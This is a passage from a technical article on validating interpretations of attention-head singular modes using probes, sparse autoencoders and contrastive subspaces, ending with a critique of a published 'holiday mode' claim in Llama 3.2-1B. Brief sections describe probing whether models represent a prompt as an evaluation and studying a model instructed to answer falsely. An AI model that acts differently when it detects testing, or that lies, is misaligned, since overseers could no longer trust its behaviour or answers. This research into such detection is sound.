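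A dose-response curve for a query-key mode should include the model's output, not only its attention weights. Multiplying σ_k by 1 − α changes the log ratio of two keys' attention weights linearly in α for any mode, meaningful or not, but the model's answers need not change linearly. If the answers change steadily while the mode's projections stay within their normal range, the model probably relies on the mode for ordinary text. The evidence is much weaker if the answers change only when the researcher amplifies the mode several-fold, as with most predictions of "she" in the pronoun experiment.

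The researcher could also take a graded series of values from other sentences. For "bow" in the rosin sentence, the researcher could insert the query projections that the word has in sentences about a cellist, an archer and a ship. If the mode encodes the relation and the model uses it, attention to "violinist" and the answer to a question about the bow's owner should change least with the cellist's value and most with the ship's. The model produces each of these projections for a real sentence, so the test does not depend on amplification.

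## Agreement with probes, sparse autoencoders and contrast-built subspaces

A singular mode is less likely to be an accident of the decomposition if another method also finds u_k or v_k. Singular value decomposition uses only the weights, whereas a probe starts from labelled examples, a sparse autoencoder from the model's vectors for ordinary text, and a contrast method from pairs of tokens that do or do not stand in a chosen relation. Agreement is stronger evidence when it would rarely happen by chance and when a single mistake is unlikely to have produced both results.

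### What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe learns a weight vector w from labelled tokens, so that x·w is high when x is the vector of a token with the property and low otherwise. A probe with enough parameters can also memorise which words have which label, so high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the vectors encode the property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags follow no linguistic rule, the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang used vectors from ELMo, a language model from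 before transformers were widely used.

| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Grammatical dependency | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |

The bilinear probe matters most here because it scores a pair of tokens as x_i^T A x_j, the same form as an attention score. Its task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task instead randomly assigned each vocabulary word a fixed target, which was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe learned these arbitrary assignments almost as well as the real grammar, so functions of this form, including attention scores, can easily follow rules about particular words.

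Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the probe uses word identity in the first layer, where it is easier to read.

Control tasks detect memorisation, but they miss the lexical confound that matters most for a semantic claim. If a probe for tool names uses only token embeddings, it can still recognise a tool name it has never seen, because tool names have similar embeddings. It will do badly on random labels, because the words that share a label have no such similarity. The probe will therefore be highly selective even though it uses only lexical information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a different assumption, that accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its prompting-based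 probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective probe.

Newer work adapts the controls to specific alternative explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from a hidden state whether patching it in will recover the correct answer. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control for a query-key mode would be to shuffle the labels "related" and "unrelated" among token pairs at the same distance.

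*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a baseline that uses only the words of the text, not the model's vectors. For three of its models, the probes beat this baseline in most layers but not all. A probe that does no better than the baseline gives no reason to think that the model has added anything to the words.

### Probes that are equally accurate but measure different things

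Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a probe measures, as Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for a correlated property, which Klein calls a nuisance. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every text with the target property above every text without it, so both are perfect by the usual measure. But the second score also changes when N changes and T stays the same.

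Klein then measured how much this matters. One set of probes was trained to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In the training data, gender matched the profession's majority 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. When a language model rewrote a biography to change only the person's gender, the scores of these probes moved by between 9% and 42% of the average gap between the two professions. When gender and profession were uncorrelated in the training data, the scores of the most accurate probes moved by at most 8% of this gap on average, in either direction.

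This dependence came from the probe's training data, not from any natural link between the properties. Klein found that when the training data tied first-person wording to the label, probes for negative reviews picked it up at least as readily as negation, although it has no connection to sentiment in ordinary reviews. A probe trained on sentences in which every musical "bow" follows "violinist" is therefore likely to respond partly to "violinist". Klein recommends naming the plausible nuisances in advance and, where possible, editing the text so that only one of them changes. The word sets for separating meaning from wording, grammar and position can do this for probes as well as for modes.

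The choice of prompt can affect a direction as much as the choice of examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model represents a prompt as a test. Each direction was the difference between the average vectors of prompts worded as an evaluation and prompts worded as ordinary use. Noël crossed six evaluation wordings with six ordinary-use wordings around identical task text, in ten models. Directions from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37.

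This limits what a comparison with a singular mode can show. If each probe direction consists of a shared core and an unrelated part due to its wording, a cosine of 0.37 between directions implies that even a mode pointing exactly along the core would have a cosine of only about 0.61 with any one of them. Averaging ten independently worded directions would raise this to about 0.93, so the average is a better direction to compare the mode with.

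Agreement between a mode and a probe would also mean more if the probe worked on varied sentences than if it had been trained and tested on only one template. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) trains probes on controlled sentences about spatial layouts and then applies them to more natural sentences in English, French, Italian and Spanish. The probes do substantially better than chance and than an untrained baseline.

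### Why the head may not read what a probe reads

A probe can use the whole residual stream, but a head reads a query token only through W_Q. Let f be the difference between the average residual stream vectors of tokens with and without a property. The average queries of the two groups differ by W_Q f. If f is perpendicular to every row of W_Q, this difference is zero, however accurate the probe is. In a model with 2,048 dimensions and 64-dimensional heads, a random direction has only about 3% of its squared length in the subspace that a given head's W_Q can read.

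Training a second probe on the queries W_Q x tests whether the information reaches the head. If the probe cannot recover the property, that is strong evidence against the claim. Even if it can, the head may not use the property, because a query direction affects attention only if the keys vary along the corresponding direction. A probe that reads one token also cannot show a relation between two tokens.

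Testing a claim about one mode doesn't require a new probe, because the projection x·u_k is already a linear readout. The researcher can measure how well this projection separates tokens with the property from tokens without it. If it separates them no better than the head's other 63 projections do, the accuracy of a separate probe is little evidence that mode k encodes the property.

Comparing a probe with the model's output can reveal the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, against 0.61 expected by chance.

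Tiwari and colleagues then removed features while the model ran. Removing 16 of the shared features changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing probe-aligned features that were not shared changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and other probe-aligned features was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Part of the gap is also expected, since the shared features were selected partly for their effect on the answer. Still, many features with large probe weights had little effect on the output, and an analyst could not have identified them from those weights.

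### Chance levels for cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of agreement between two directions. For two random directions in d dimensions, its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. A cosine of 0.10 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance for a pair that the researcher picked in advance.

In a dictionary of 32,768 random features, the largest absolute cosine with a given mode is typically about 0.10, so a best match of that size is unremarkable. Searching across 10,000 modes as well gives about 330 million pairs, and the best of these reaches about 0.13 by chance. These values are higher in a smaller model, because the standard deviation of the cosine grows as the number of dimensions falls.

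A cosine can also be far above chance when the match is poor. In 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of 0.30 is more than 13 standard deviations from zero, but its square is 0.09, so 91% of the mode's squared length lies outside the feature's direction.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat here, as they are for descriptions. Two directions can have a similarity of 0.2 just because both have a component along the same high-variance dimension. Comparing rotated directions from the same head with the same dictionary therefore gives a more realistic chance level.

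### Correcting for covariance

Correlated features cause the opposite error, making a true match look poor. By the whitening theorem from the toy model, a head's singular vector can differ from the feature it detects, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that in two dimensions of the residual stream, tokens have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If a feature adds the direction (3, 1), multiplying that direction by the inverse of the covariance gives its detector, (0.03, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.34, even though this is the correct detector for the feature.

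Multiplying the singular vector by the covariance matrix of the token vectors recovers (3, 1). In practice, this means computing the covariance of each coordinate of x with the projection x·u_k over many query tokens. The toy theorem uses the overlaps between features instead of the covariance of tokens. The two agree up to scale if features vary independently and by equal amounts. Real features do not vary this way, so the correction is approximate.

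The correction also raises the chance level. If one of 2,048 dimensions has a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, two random directions have a cosine near zero before the correction. Afterward, both point largely along the high-variance dimension, and more than half of all pairs have a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value. A corrected cosine of 0.5 would then not be evidence of agreement, so the random directions need the same correction.

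Which singular vector to compare also depends on which direction the other method provides. A logistic probe's weight vector and an SAE feature's encoder direction both read from a token, as u_k does, so they can be compared with u_k directly. A difference of averages and an SAE feature's decoder direction describe what the property adds to a token, so they are better compared with the corrected singular vector.

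Correlating the two readouts, x·u_k and x·w, over a sample of tokens avoids much of this. With the variances of 100 and 1 from the example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) look nearly opposite by cosine (−0.8), but their readouts have a correlation of 0.83 because both depend mostly on the first coordinate. On ordinary text, the two directions would rank tokens in much the same way. Sentences chosen to vary the second coordinate would show how they differ.

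### Comparing a dictionary with both sides of a mode

An SAE feature that matches u_k describes only what the mode reads from query tokens. Showing a relation requires a feature f that matches u_k and a feature g that matches v_k, both on the same pole. The best match for each vector can reach 0.10 by chance, so finding a match for both is weak evidence.

A mode should also match the same feature whether it is compared with encoder or decoder directions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the features of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with those of its own autoencoders, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Most features with a close match in one space also had one in the other, but a smaller group matched different features in the two spaces. If a mode matched different features in this way, that would be a reason not to borrow either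 feature's label.

Matching directions still does not show that the head connects the two features. The query-key matrix gives this directly. If d_f and d_g are the decoder directions of the two features, their interaction is

d_f^T M d_g = Σ_k σ_k (d_f·u_k)(v_k·d_g)

Multiplying it by the two features' activations and dividing by √d_h gives this pair's contribution to the attention score. The sum on the right splits the interaction into one term per mode, so we can use it to answer two questions about mode k.

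Suppose that σ_k is 5, d_f·u_k is 0.3 and v_k·d_g is 0.4. Mode k then contributes 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the pair's interaction. If the whole interaction is 1.5, mode k accounts for 40% of it and the head's other modes account for the rest. Now suppose the features have activations of 4 and 5 in a particular sentence and d_h is 64. The pair adds 4 × 5 × 0.6 / 8 = 1.5 through mode k. If the mode's total contribution in that sentence is 3, the pair accounts for half of it. The mode can be described as "links f to g" only if the pair's share of the mode's contribution is high across many sentences. The mode's share of the pair's interaction shows whether the mode is the main route for the pair or one of several.

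Running this calculation for every pair of features creates its own selection problem. The LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* examines the heads of one Gemma 2 layer using a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the layer before, which gives about 260 million possible pairs for each head. Restricting the search to features that are active on real token pairs leaves a few thousand feature pairs per attention score and excludes strong interactions between features that never occur together.

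### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study of this kind is by researchers at Anthropic. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and wrote each token's vector as

x_i = Σ_f a_f(i) d_f + b + e_i

where a_f(i) is the activation of feature f, b is a constant bias, and e_i is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Putting this into the attention score for both tokens turns it into a sum over feature pairs, plus terms that involve the bias or the error. They sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features. To decide which heads to examine, they calculate how much of one feature's influence on another, one layer later, passes through each head.

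In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of "Sally", only within these heads' attention calculation. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead. To get this result, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate.

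A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a single mode may be the wrong unit. Features for "Mary" on the query side interacted with features for "the token after Mary" on the key side, and features for names of aunts and uncles separately interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two interactions were weak. A single mode carrying both would have produced strong cross terms, because it multiplies everything it reads from the query by everything it reads from the key. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the interactions have a rank of at least two, and they call even this a drastic simplification. The query-side bias also interacted with name features on the key side, so part of the attention to names did not depend on the content of the query.

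The example closest to a semantic relation involves correctness. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features for "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raised the scores of one group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, and lowered the scores of another group, the discordance heads. Features for "red" and "banana" had the reverse effect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

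The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A short word list can't easily explain a head that detects agreement between colours and fruit as well as between numbers. Kamath and colleagues also observed that the eigenvalues of M skew positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, which they could check without an SAE. A head with positive eigenvalues tends to favour keys whose vectors resemble the query's.

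This is good evidence that some heads compute something like agreement in meaning, but weaker evidence about any one mode. The two poles of a single mode could represent two colours, but a head that also handles purple grapes and green limes needs more dimensions. The cases also come from only a handful of prompts, and the feature names are themselves descriptions that need testing. Kamath and colleagues add that rotary embedding contributes positional information that the sum over features leaves out, and that the method explains the score at each position but does not automatically show which competing keys mattered.

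### Subspaces built from a contrast

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg, starts from a concept and asks where in a head's queries and keys it lies. Let q = W_Q x_i and k = W_K x_j. The researcher collects keys that match the query on the concept and keys that do not, with everything else as similar as possible, and computes

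ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | no match]

where E is an average over many samples. ΔC is a d_h by d_h matrix. Its singular value decomposition gives directions for the concept on the query side and on the key side. To estimate the concept's rank, the method counts how many singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a task with known answers. Each of 16 tokens carries a label and two hidden codes, z_1 and z_2, which are lists of r_1 and r_2 values. A query contains the codes of one of these tokens, and a single attention head has to find that token and report its label. To isolate z_1, they compare keys that match the query on z_1 with keys that do not, while z_2 is the same in both. The effect of z_2 then cancels. Terms that mix the two codes vanish because the codes are independent and average zero. Only the interaction due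 to z_1 is left:

ΔC = W_Q B_1 (E[z z^T] − E[z z'^T]) A_1^T W_K^T

Here B_1 and A_1 are the matrices that write z_1 into query and key tokens, z is the query's code, and z' is a different code. If each entry of the code is +1 or −1, the bracket equals the identity matrix times 2^r/(2^r − 1), where r is the code's length. The bracket therefore has full rank, and ΔC has rank r_1 if the head preserves the whole code.

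In trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions, the method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head packed both codes into shared dimensions, and the method recovered the wrong ranks. Even with enough dimensions, the head split a code into its independent components, so its units were not the ones the researcher had defined.

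Lee and colleagues then swapped the coordinates of two keys within the recovered subspaces. In a test with 51,200 samples, swapping them for both codes moved all the attention from the original token to the other. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. This comparison becomes less informative as the two ranks approach the head's dimension, because a random swap then replaces almost the whole key.

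### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts for Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, each listing items from several categories and then asking for one category. They selected the three heads that most favoured the requested items. The query was the last token of the prompt. For each category, the matching keys were its items and the non-matching keys were the remaining items. ΔC had rank one every time for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

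They combined the five directions into a subspace and swapped key coordinates within it on 1,000 test prompts. This shifted attention from items of the requested category to items of another, much more than swapping coordinates in a random five-dimensional subspace did. Some attention did not move, which they attribute to features the method had not captured.

A rank of one looks like support for single modes, but it follows largely from the design. All the queries for one category make the same kind of request. If queries and keys vary independently around their averages, then

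ΔC = q̄ (k̄_fruit − k̄_other)^T

where q̄ is the average query and the other two are average keys. This is one column times one row for any head at all. The key direction does separate fruit from other items. The query direction is only the average query, including everything it has in common with requests for animals. The swaps changed keys, so they do not fill this gap. Lee and colleagues' plots do show queries and keys of the same category in corresponding places, which suggests a real match. Subtracting the average query for other categories as well would isolate it, just as the interaction term does for a single mode.

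Their other task has a stricter design. The model is told which box holds each of nine objects, such as the jam in box Z, and must then name the box that holds one of them. A head can find the box from the object's place in the list or from the object's identity, which Lee and colleagues call a lexical mechanism. They built a contrast for each mechanism and applied both contrasts to the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

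| Contrast in Llama 3.1-8B | Rank | Effect of exchanging key coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| One category against the others | 1 each | Five categories together shift some attention |
| Place in the list | usually 2 or 3 | Shifts some attention |
| Identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 | Shifts some attention |
| Place and identity together | – | Shifts most of the attention |

Random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The rank for identity levelled off once the prompts contained enough different objects. These heads therefore combine order with identity, and neither fits in a single mode, as the rank-one limit predicts. Lee and colleagues repeated the swaps for categories and boxes in Qwen 3-4B Instruct, but they report ranks only for Llama.

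None of these subspaces has been compared with the head's singular modes, and the comparison needs some care. ΔC describes queries and keys inside the head, while u_k and v_k are directions in the residual stream. If r is a key direction of length one from ΔC, exchanging a key's coordinate along r changes only the term

(x_i · W_Q^T r)(x_j · W_K^T r)

W_Q^T r is the counterpart of u_k, and W_K^T r is the counterpart of v_k. In a model without rotary embedding, both counterparts depend on the arbitrary choice of axes inside the head. Rotary embedding removes most of the freedom to choose those axes, so this dependence is weaker in Llama and Qwen.

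A simpler comparison uses attention scores instead of cosines. The average score of matching keys minus the average score of the others equals the sum of ΔC's diagonal entries divided by √d_h, and this difference splits exactly into one contribution per mode. If fruit items score 4.0 higher on average than other items when the prompt asks for fruit, and mode 5 contributes 2.8 of this, then mode 5 accounts for 70% of the head's preference. With rotary embedding, the split requires folded token vectors.

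### Starting from a concept or from the weights

A contrast can only reveal relations the researcher thought to test. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest decomposition without human labels as a next step. A contrast also includes every difference between the matching and non-matching keys, so if the fruit words in the prompts are shorter or rarer than the other words, length or rarity becomes part of the "fruit" direction.

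Decomposing the query-key matrix gives a complete list of modes without any labels, including modes for relations that nobody has named. But the decomposition always produces perpendicular axes, even if the concepts are not perpendicular, and it doesn't show what the modes mean. A contrast is therefore most useful for testing a mode that the researcher found some other way. The researcher writes the contrast for the claimed relation, without looking at the mode's top examples again, and checks how much of the resulting preference the mode accounts for.

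### A confound that several methods share

Agreement between methods is persuasive only if the methods can err independently. Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of mistaking a lexical direction for a semantic one. If the errors are independent, all three methods make this mistake in 2.7% of cases. If the errors all come from the same word list, that can rise to 30%, in which case the second and third methods add no evidence.

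These methods are likely to share mistakes because the model, the SAE and the probe all depend on text in which words and meanings occur together. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shared surface wording can distort similarity between a model's internal vectors. An SAE trained on those vectors can have a feature for a group of tool names, a probe can pick up the same names from its labels, and a contrast can pick them up from its lists. All three would then agree with a mode that responds only to those names.

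Using different text for each method helps a little, but using different words helps more. For the claim about professions and instruments, the researcher could train the probe on violinists and cellists, build the contrast from organists and percussionists, and measure the mode on draughtsmen and anglers. If the methods still agree, the agreement cannot come from a shared list of words, although it could still come from the similarity of the words' starting vectors.

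A stronger test compares the mode's projection with two probes, only one of which can rely on the word alone. The researcher trains the first on sentences where "bow" nearly always has its musical sense, and the second on otherwise similar sentences where both senses are equally common, so that probe needs the context. If the projection correlates with the first probe but not the second, the agreement was lexical. The researcher can also remove the direction that separates the words from each other before comparing methods. Klein tried this kind of removal for gender, and it reduced the effect of gender edits in Qwen from 22% of the gap between professions to 7%, so some of the confound is likely to remain.

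### When the methods disagree

A mode can encode a relation and still have a low cosine with a probe or SAE feature, for many reasons. The singular vector may need correcting for covariance, or the probe may reflect the wording of its prompts. The SAE's dictionary may split the feature across several entries or lack it, as often happened in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. The head may spread the relation over modes with nearly equal singular values, in which case the modes should match as a group even if no single one does.

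Disagreement counts against the claim when these explanations have been ruled out and the readouts themselves differ. Suppose a probe trained on balanced data separates musical bows from ships' bows in new sentences, and so does a probe on the head's queries. If mode k's query projection is the same for both senses, mode k does not carry information that the head's queries contain. The description of mode k is then wrong for this distinction, regardless of its top examples.

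If the probe on the head's queries also fails, the problem is in the head. If every probe fails, even on the full residual stream, the model may not represent the distinction at that layer in a form that a linear probe can detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which nonlinear probes recovered syntactic structure more accurately than linear ones. A nonlinear probe's success would not show that the mode encodes the relation, because a mode reads each token through a single linear projection.

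## A published claim examined: the holiday mode in Llama 3.2-1B

Cho and colleagues describe one singular mode in enough detail to apply these tests to it. It is the second mode of head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model with 16 layers of 32 heads each. In their account, the query side responds to holiday-related words such as "pumpkin" and the key side to words for seasonal events such as "Halloween". When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends back to "Halloween" and copies information about it into the vector for "pumpkin". The vector then represents a Halloween pumpkin rather than an ordinary vegetable.

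### From 12,288 directions to one mode

Cho and colleagues decomposed two matrices for each of the 512 heads, the query-key matrix and the matrix that determines what the head copies. They kept the three strongest singular vectors on each side of each matrix. They treated the two signs of every vector as separate features, which improves on searches that mix a mode's two poles. This gives 2 × 512 × 3 × 4 = 12,288 directions, half of them from the query-key matrices.

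The search covers only the three strongest query-key modes in each head, or 1,536 of the model's 32,768. Franco and Crovella choose modes by how much they contribute to a particular attention score, so their selection can include much weaker ones.

To describe the directions, Cho and colleagues used the method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which was designed for SAE features. They ran the model on 5 million tokens from the Pile and had a language model describe each direction from the 16 passages that activated it most. A judge then used the description to sort 28 passages by whether they activate the direction. Of these, 8 do and 20 random ones do not. Cho and colleagues don't specify whether the 8 could include passages used to write the description.

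In the paper, the two directions of the holiday mode are labelled q_2 and k_2 (u_2 and v_2 in the notation used so far), and the mode's singular value is 5.05. The description of q_2, about words for celebrating festivals, particularly Christmas, scores 0.96. The description of k_2, about months, holidays and seasonal events, scores 1.00. "Pumpkin" fits the first description only loosely, since it names a vegetable, but by layer 11 earlier heads may have added information about Halloween to its vector.

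### What the scores measure

The score is F1, which combines the share of accepted passages that really activate the direction with the share of activating passages that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of activating passages that the judge accepts, FP the number of random passages it accepts, and FN the number of activating passages it rejects. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random prediction. But a judge who flips a coin for each passage would on average accept 4 activating passages and 10 random ones, which gives a score of about 0.36. A judge who accepts everything would score 0.44. The published baseline therefore makes the scores look somewhat more impressive than they are, although 0.96 and 1.00 are far above all three baselines.

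The F1 score of 0.96 also cannot come from a single run over 28 passages, 8 of them activating, because a perfect run scores 1 and one mistake lowers that to 0.94 or 0.93. It may be an average of several runs.

Lucky guessing does not plausibly explain the result for k_2. A judge who picked 8 of the 28 passages at random would choose the right ones about once in 3.1 million attempts, so such a result would be unlikely even in a search over 12,288 directions. The small sample leaves more doubt about how well the description fits other activating passages. Even if the judge accepts all 8, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence bound. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating and 50 random passages, and draws the activating ones from ten levels of activation. A perfect result with that sample would raise the bound to 94% and would also cover passages with moderate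 activation.

A different draw of passages could also change the score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same SAE features under different conditions and measured how much of the variation came from stable differences between features. For the kind of score closest to this one, in which a judge sorts whole passages, those differences accounted for only 18% of the variation in Pythia-160M and 7% in Apertus-8B when the activating examples were redrawn. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

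Average scores in that study were fairly stable, so Cho and colleagues' overall distribution of scores is probably more reliable than the score of any one mode they picked from it. They say they used AI to find features suitable as examples, and they report no second test of the chosen mode on new text.

A high score also doesn't show whether a direction responds to a meaning or only to particular words. In the same table, a key direction in layer 2 scores 1.00 for the substrings "pre" and "post", and one in layer 6 scores 1.00 for the word "he". The description of k_2 could score 1.00 even if k_2 responded only to a list of words such as "Christmas", "Halloween" and "October".

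The judge also sorts whole passages, so it does not check which token activated the direction. A passage about Christmas fits the description of q_2 even if the active token is "the". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also describes a stricter test, in which the judge may accept a passage only if every marked token represents the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues found that merely rewording the description changes the scores from that test, so the test would need many repetitions.

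Most importantly, no score in the table measures q_2 and k_2 as a pair. Cho and colleagues found the top passages for each direction separately, so each score would be unchanged if the other direction came from a different mode. The evidence linking "pumpkin" to "Halloween" therefore comes from the attention maps.

### The concession and the reply

Cho and colleagues reject as "invalid" the inference from high scores to meaningful directions. They cite Heap and colleagues, who obtained good descriptions from random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues, who obtained them from autoencoders whose directions were held at or near random values. One feature that Korznikov and colleagues show from these autoencoders is for "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which is similar to a description of seasonal events.

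Many of the singular vectors score zero because the judge accepts none of their activating passages. Cho and colleagues suggest that these vectors may encode abstract functions that a description of the text cannot capture. They may also mix unrelated features. The zeros show that the method does not give every direction a good score, but only a run with random directions could show whether singular vectors score better than random ones.

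One part of Cho and colleagues' reply to the concession is that singular vectors are "intrinsically significant directions" of the attention weights. These vectors are well defined, but so are the singular vectors of a random matrix. Cho and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues for the idea that a head uses its singular vectors to detect features. But Franco and colleagues point out that several features can align with a head's singular vectors only if the features are nearly orthogonal to one another.

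The holiday head shows why this condition matters. On the copying side, Cho and colleagues describe one of the head's singular vectors as Christmas and another as pumpkin spice and Halloween. The decomposition makes these two vectors perpendicular, but the model's features for Christmas and Halloween probably overlap because both are holidays. If they do, the vectors cannot both match their features exactly.

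Cho and colleagues also reply with an ablation, in which they set the mode's singular value to zero. The attention they attribute to the mode then weakened on the text they show. The appendix has six more attention maps of this kind: two for the holiday head, three for other heads of the same model, and one for a head of the larger Llama 3-8B. For the Llama 3-8B head, the description of the query direction covers dates, the Bahamas, court cases and large donations, which reads more like a list of what the top passages contain than a meaning.

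Removing any mode that raises a score lowers that score, whatever the mode tracks. The maps do show that the mode's contribution is large enough to see on these texts. Cho and colleagues do not report averages over many texts, comparisons with other modes, or any effect on the model's predictions.

It is also unclear exactly what Cho and colleagues removed. Llama 3.2-1B uses rotary position embedding, which they do not mention, and their formula for attention leaves out the rotation. If they computed the attention maps from that formula, the maps differ from the model's real attention. If they changed the weights and let the model rotate the queries and keys as usual, the ablation also removed terms that link q_2 to other key directions.

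We can calculate how much this matters from the weights alone. The fastest pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token, so after three tokens it has turned by 172 degrees and its contribution has almost reversed. The slowest pairs barely turn over a whole page. The published description therefore applies to the real head only if C_22(Δ), the mode's strength at distance Δ, stays near 5.05 over the usual distance between "Halloween" and "pumpkin".

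### The claim against each test

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits top passages better than random ones | Passed | 0.96 and 1.00, on 28 passages per direction |
| Better described than random or mismatched directions | Not run | Cho and colleagues concede the need |
| Holds with normalisation gains and rotary embedding | Not run | The formula omits both |
| Contribution depends on both tokens | Not run | Separate descriptions of q_2 and k_2 |
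| Separates meaning from wording, grammar and position | Not run | No controlled sentences for this mode |
| Opposite pole | Not assessed | The procedure describes it, but the paper does not discuss it |
| Removal changes attention | Passed on a few texts | Attention maps, no matched modes |
| Removal changes the output | Not run | No measure of predictions |
| Agreement with a probe, an SAE or a contrast | Not run | No comparison for this mode |

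The mode has not failed any test. In their limitations section, Cho and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps: singular vectors may carry several meanings, one feature may be spread over several vectors, and automatic descriptions can be spurious or fail to generalise. They add that these are limits of the description method and not of their framework, which is fair, since the framework would work with any better method. But the evidence that this mode links holiday words to seasonal events consists of two such descriptions and some attention maps, so the limits apply in full to that claim.

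### A model for the missing experiments

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fuller investigation, though of whole heads. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends between names of places, people and teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for, which didn't fit the obvious guess that teams attend to their own players. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

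Luger and colleagues then returned to a puzzling example from an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, where "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector for "a", which the words alone don't show. Even so, they conclude that they have explained only part of what the head does with places.

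The holiday mode needs the same examination. If a top example can suggest the reverse of the real relation, a map of "pumpkin" and "Halloween" is weak evidence for a general description of the mode.

### Holiday words without a holiday

"Easter Island" contains a holiday word but has nothing to do with a holiday. If "Easter" is the key token, the clue has to come before it, as in these two sentences:

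- Of all the holidays in the year, she knew *Easter* Sunday best.
- Of all the islands in the ocean, she knew *Easter* Island best.

The researcher would compare the projection of "Easter" on k_2 in the two sentences. If it is equally high in both, the key side responds to the word, and the semantic description is wrong for this case. If it is much lower in the second sentence, context affects the projection. The mode might still depend on the word "holidays", so the full set of sentences should include other clues, such as a church service or a public holiday on Monday.

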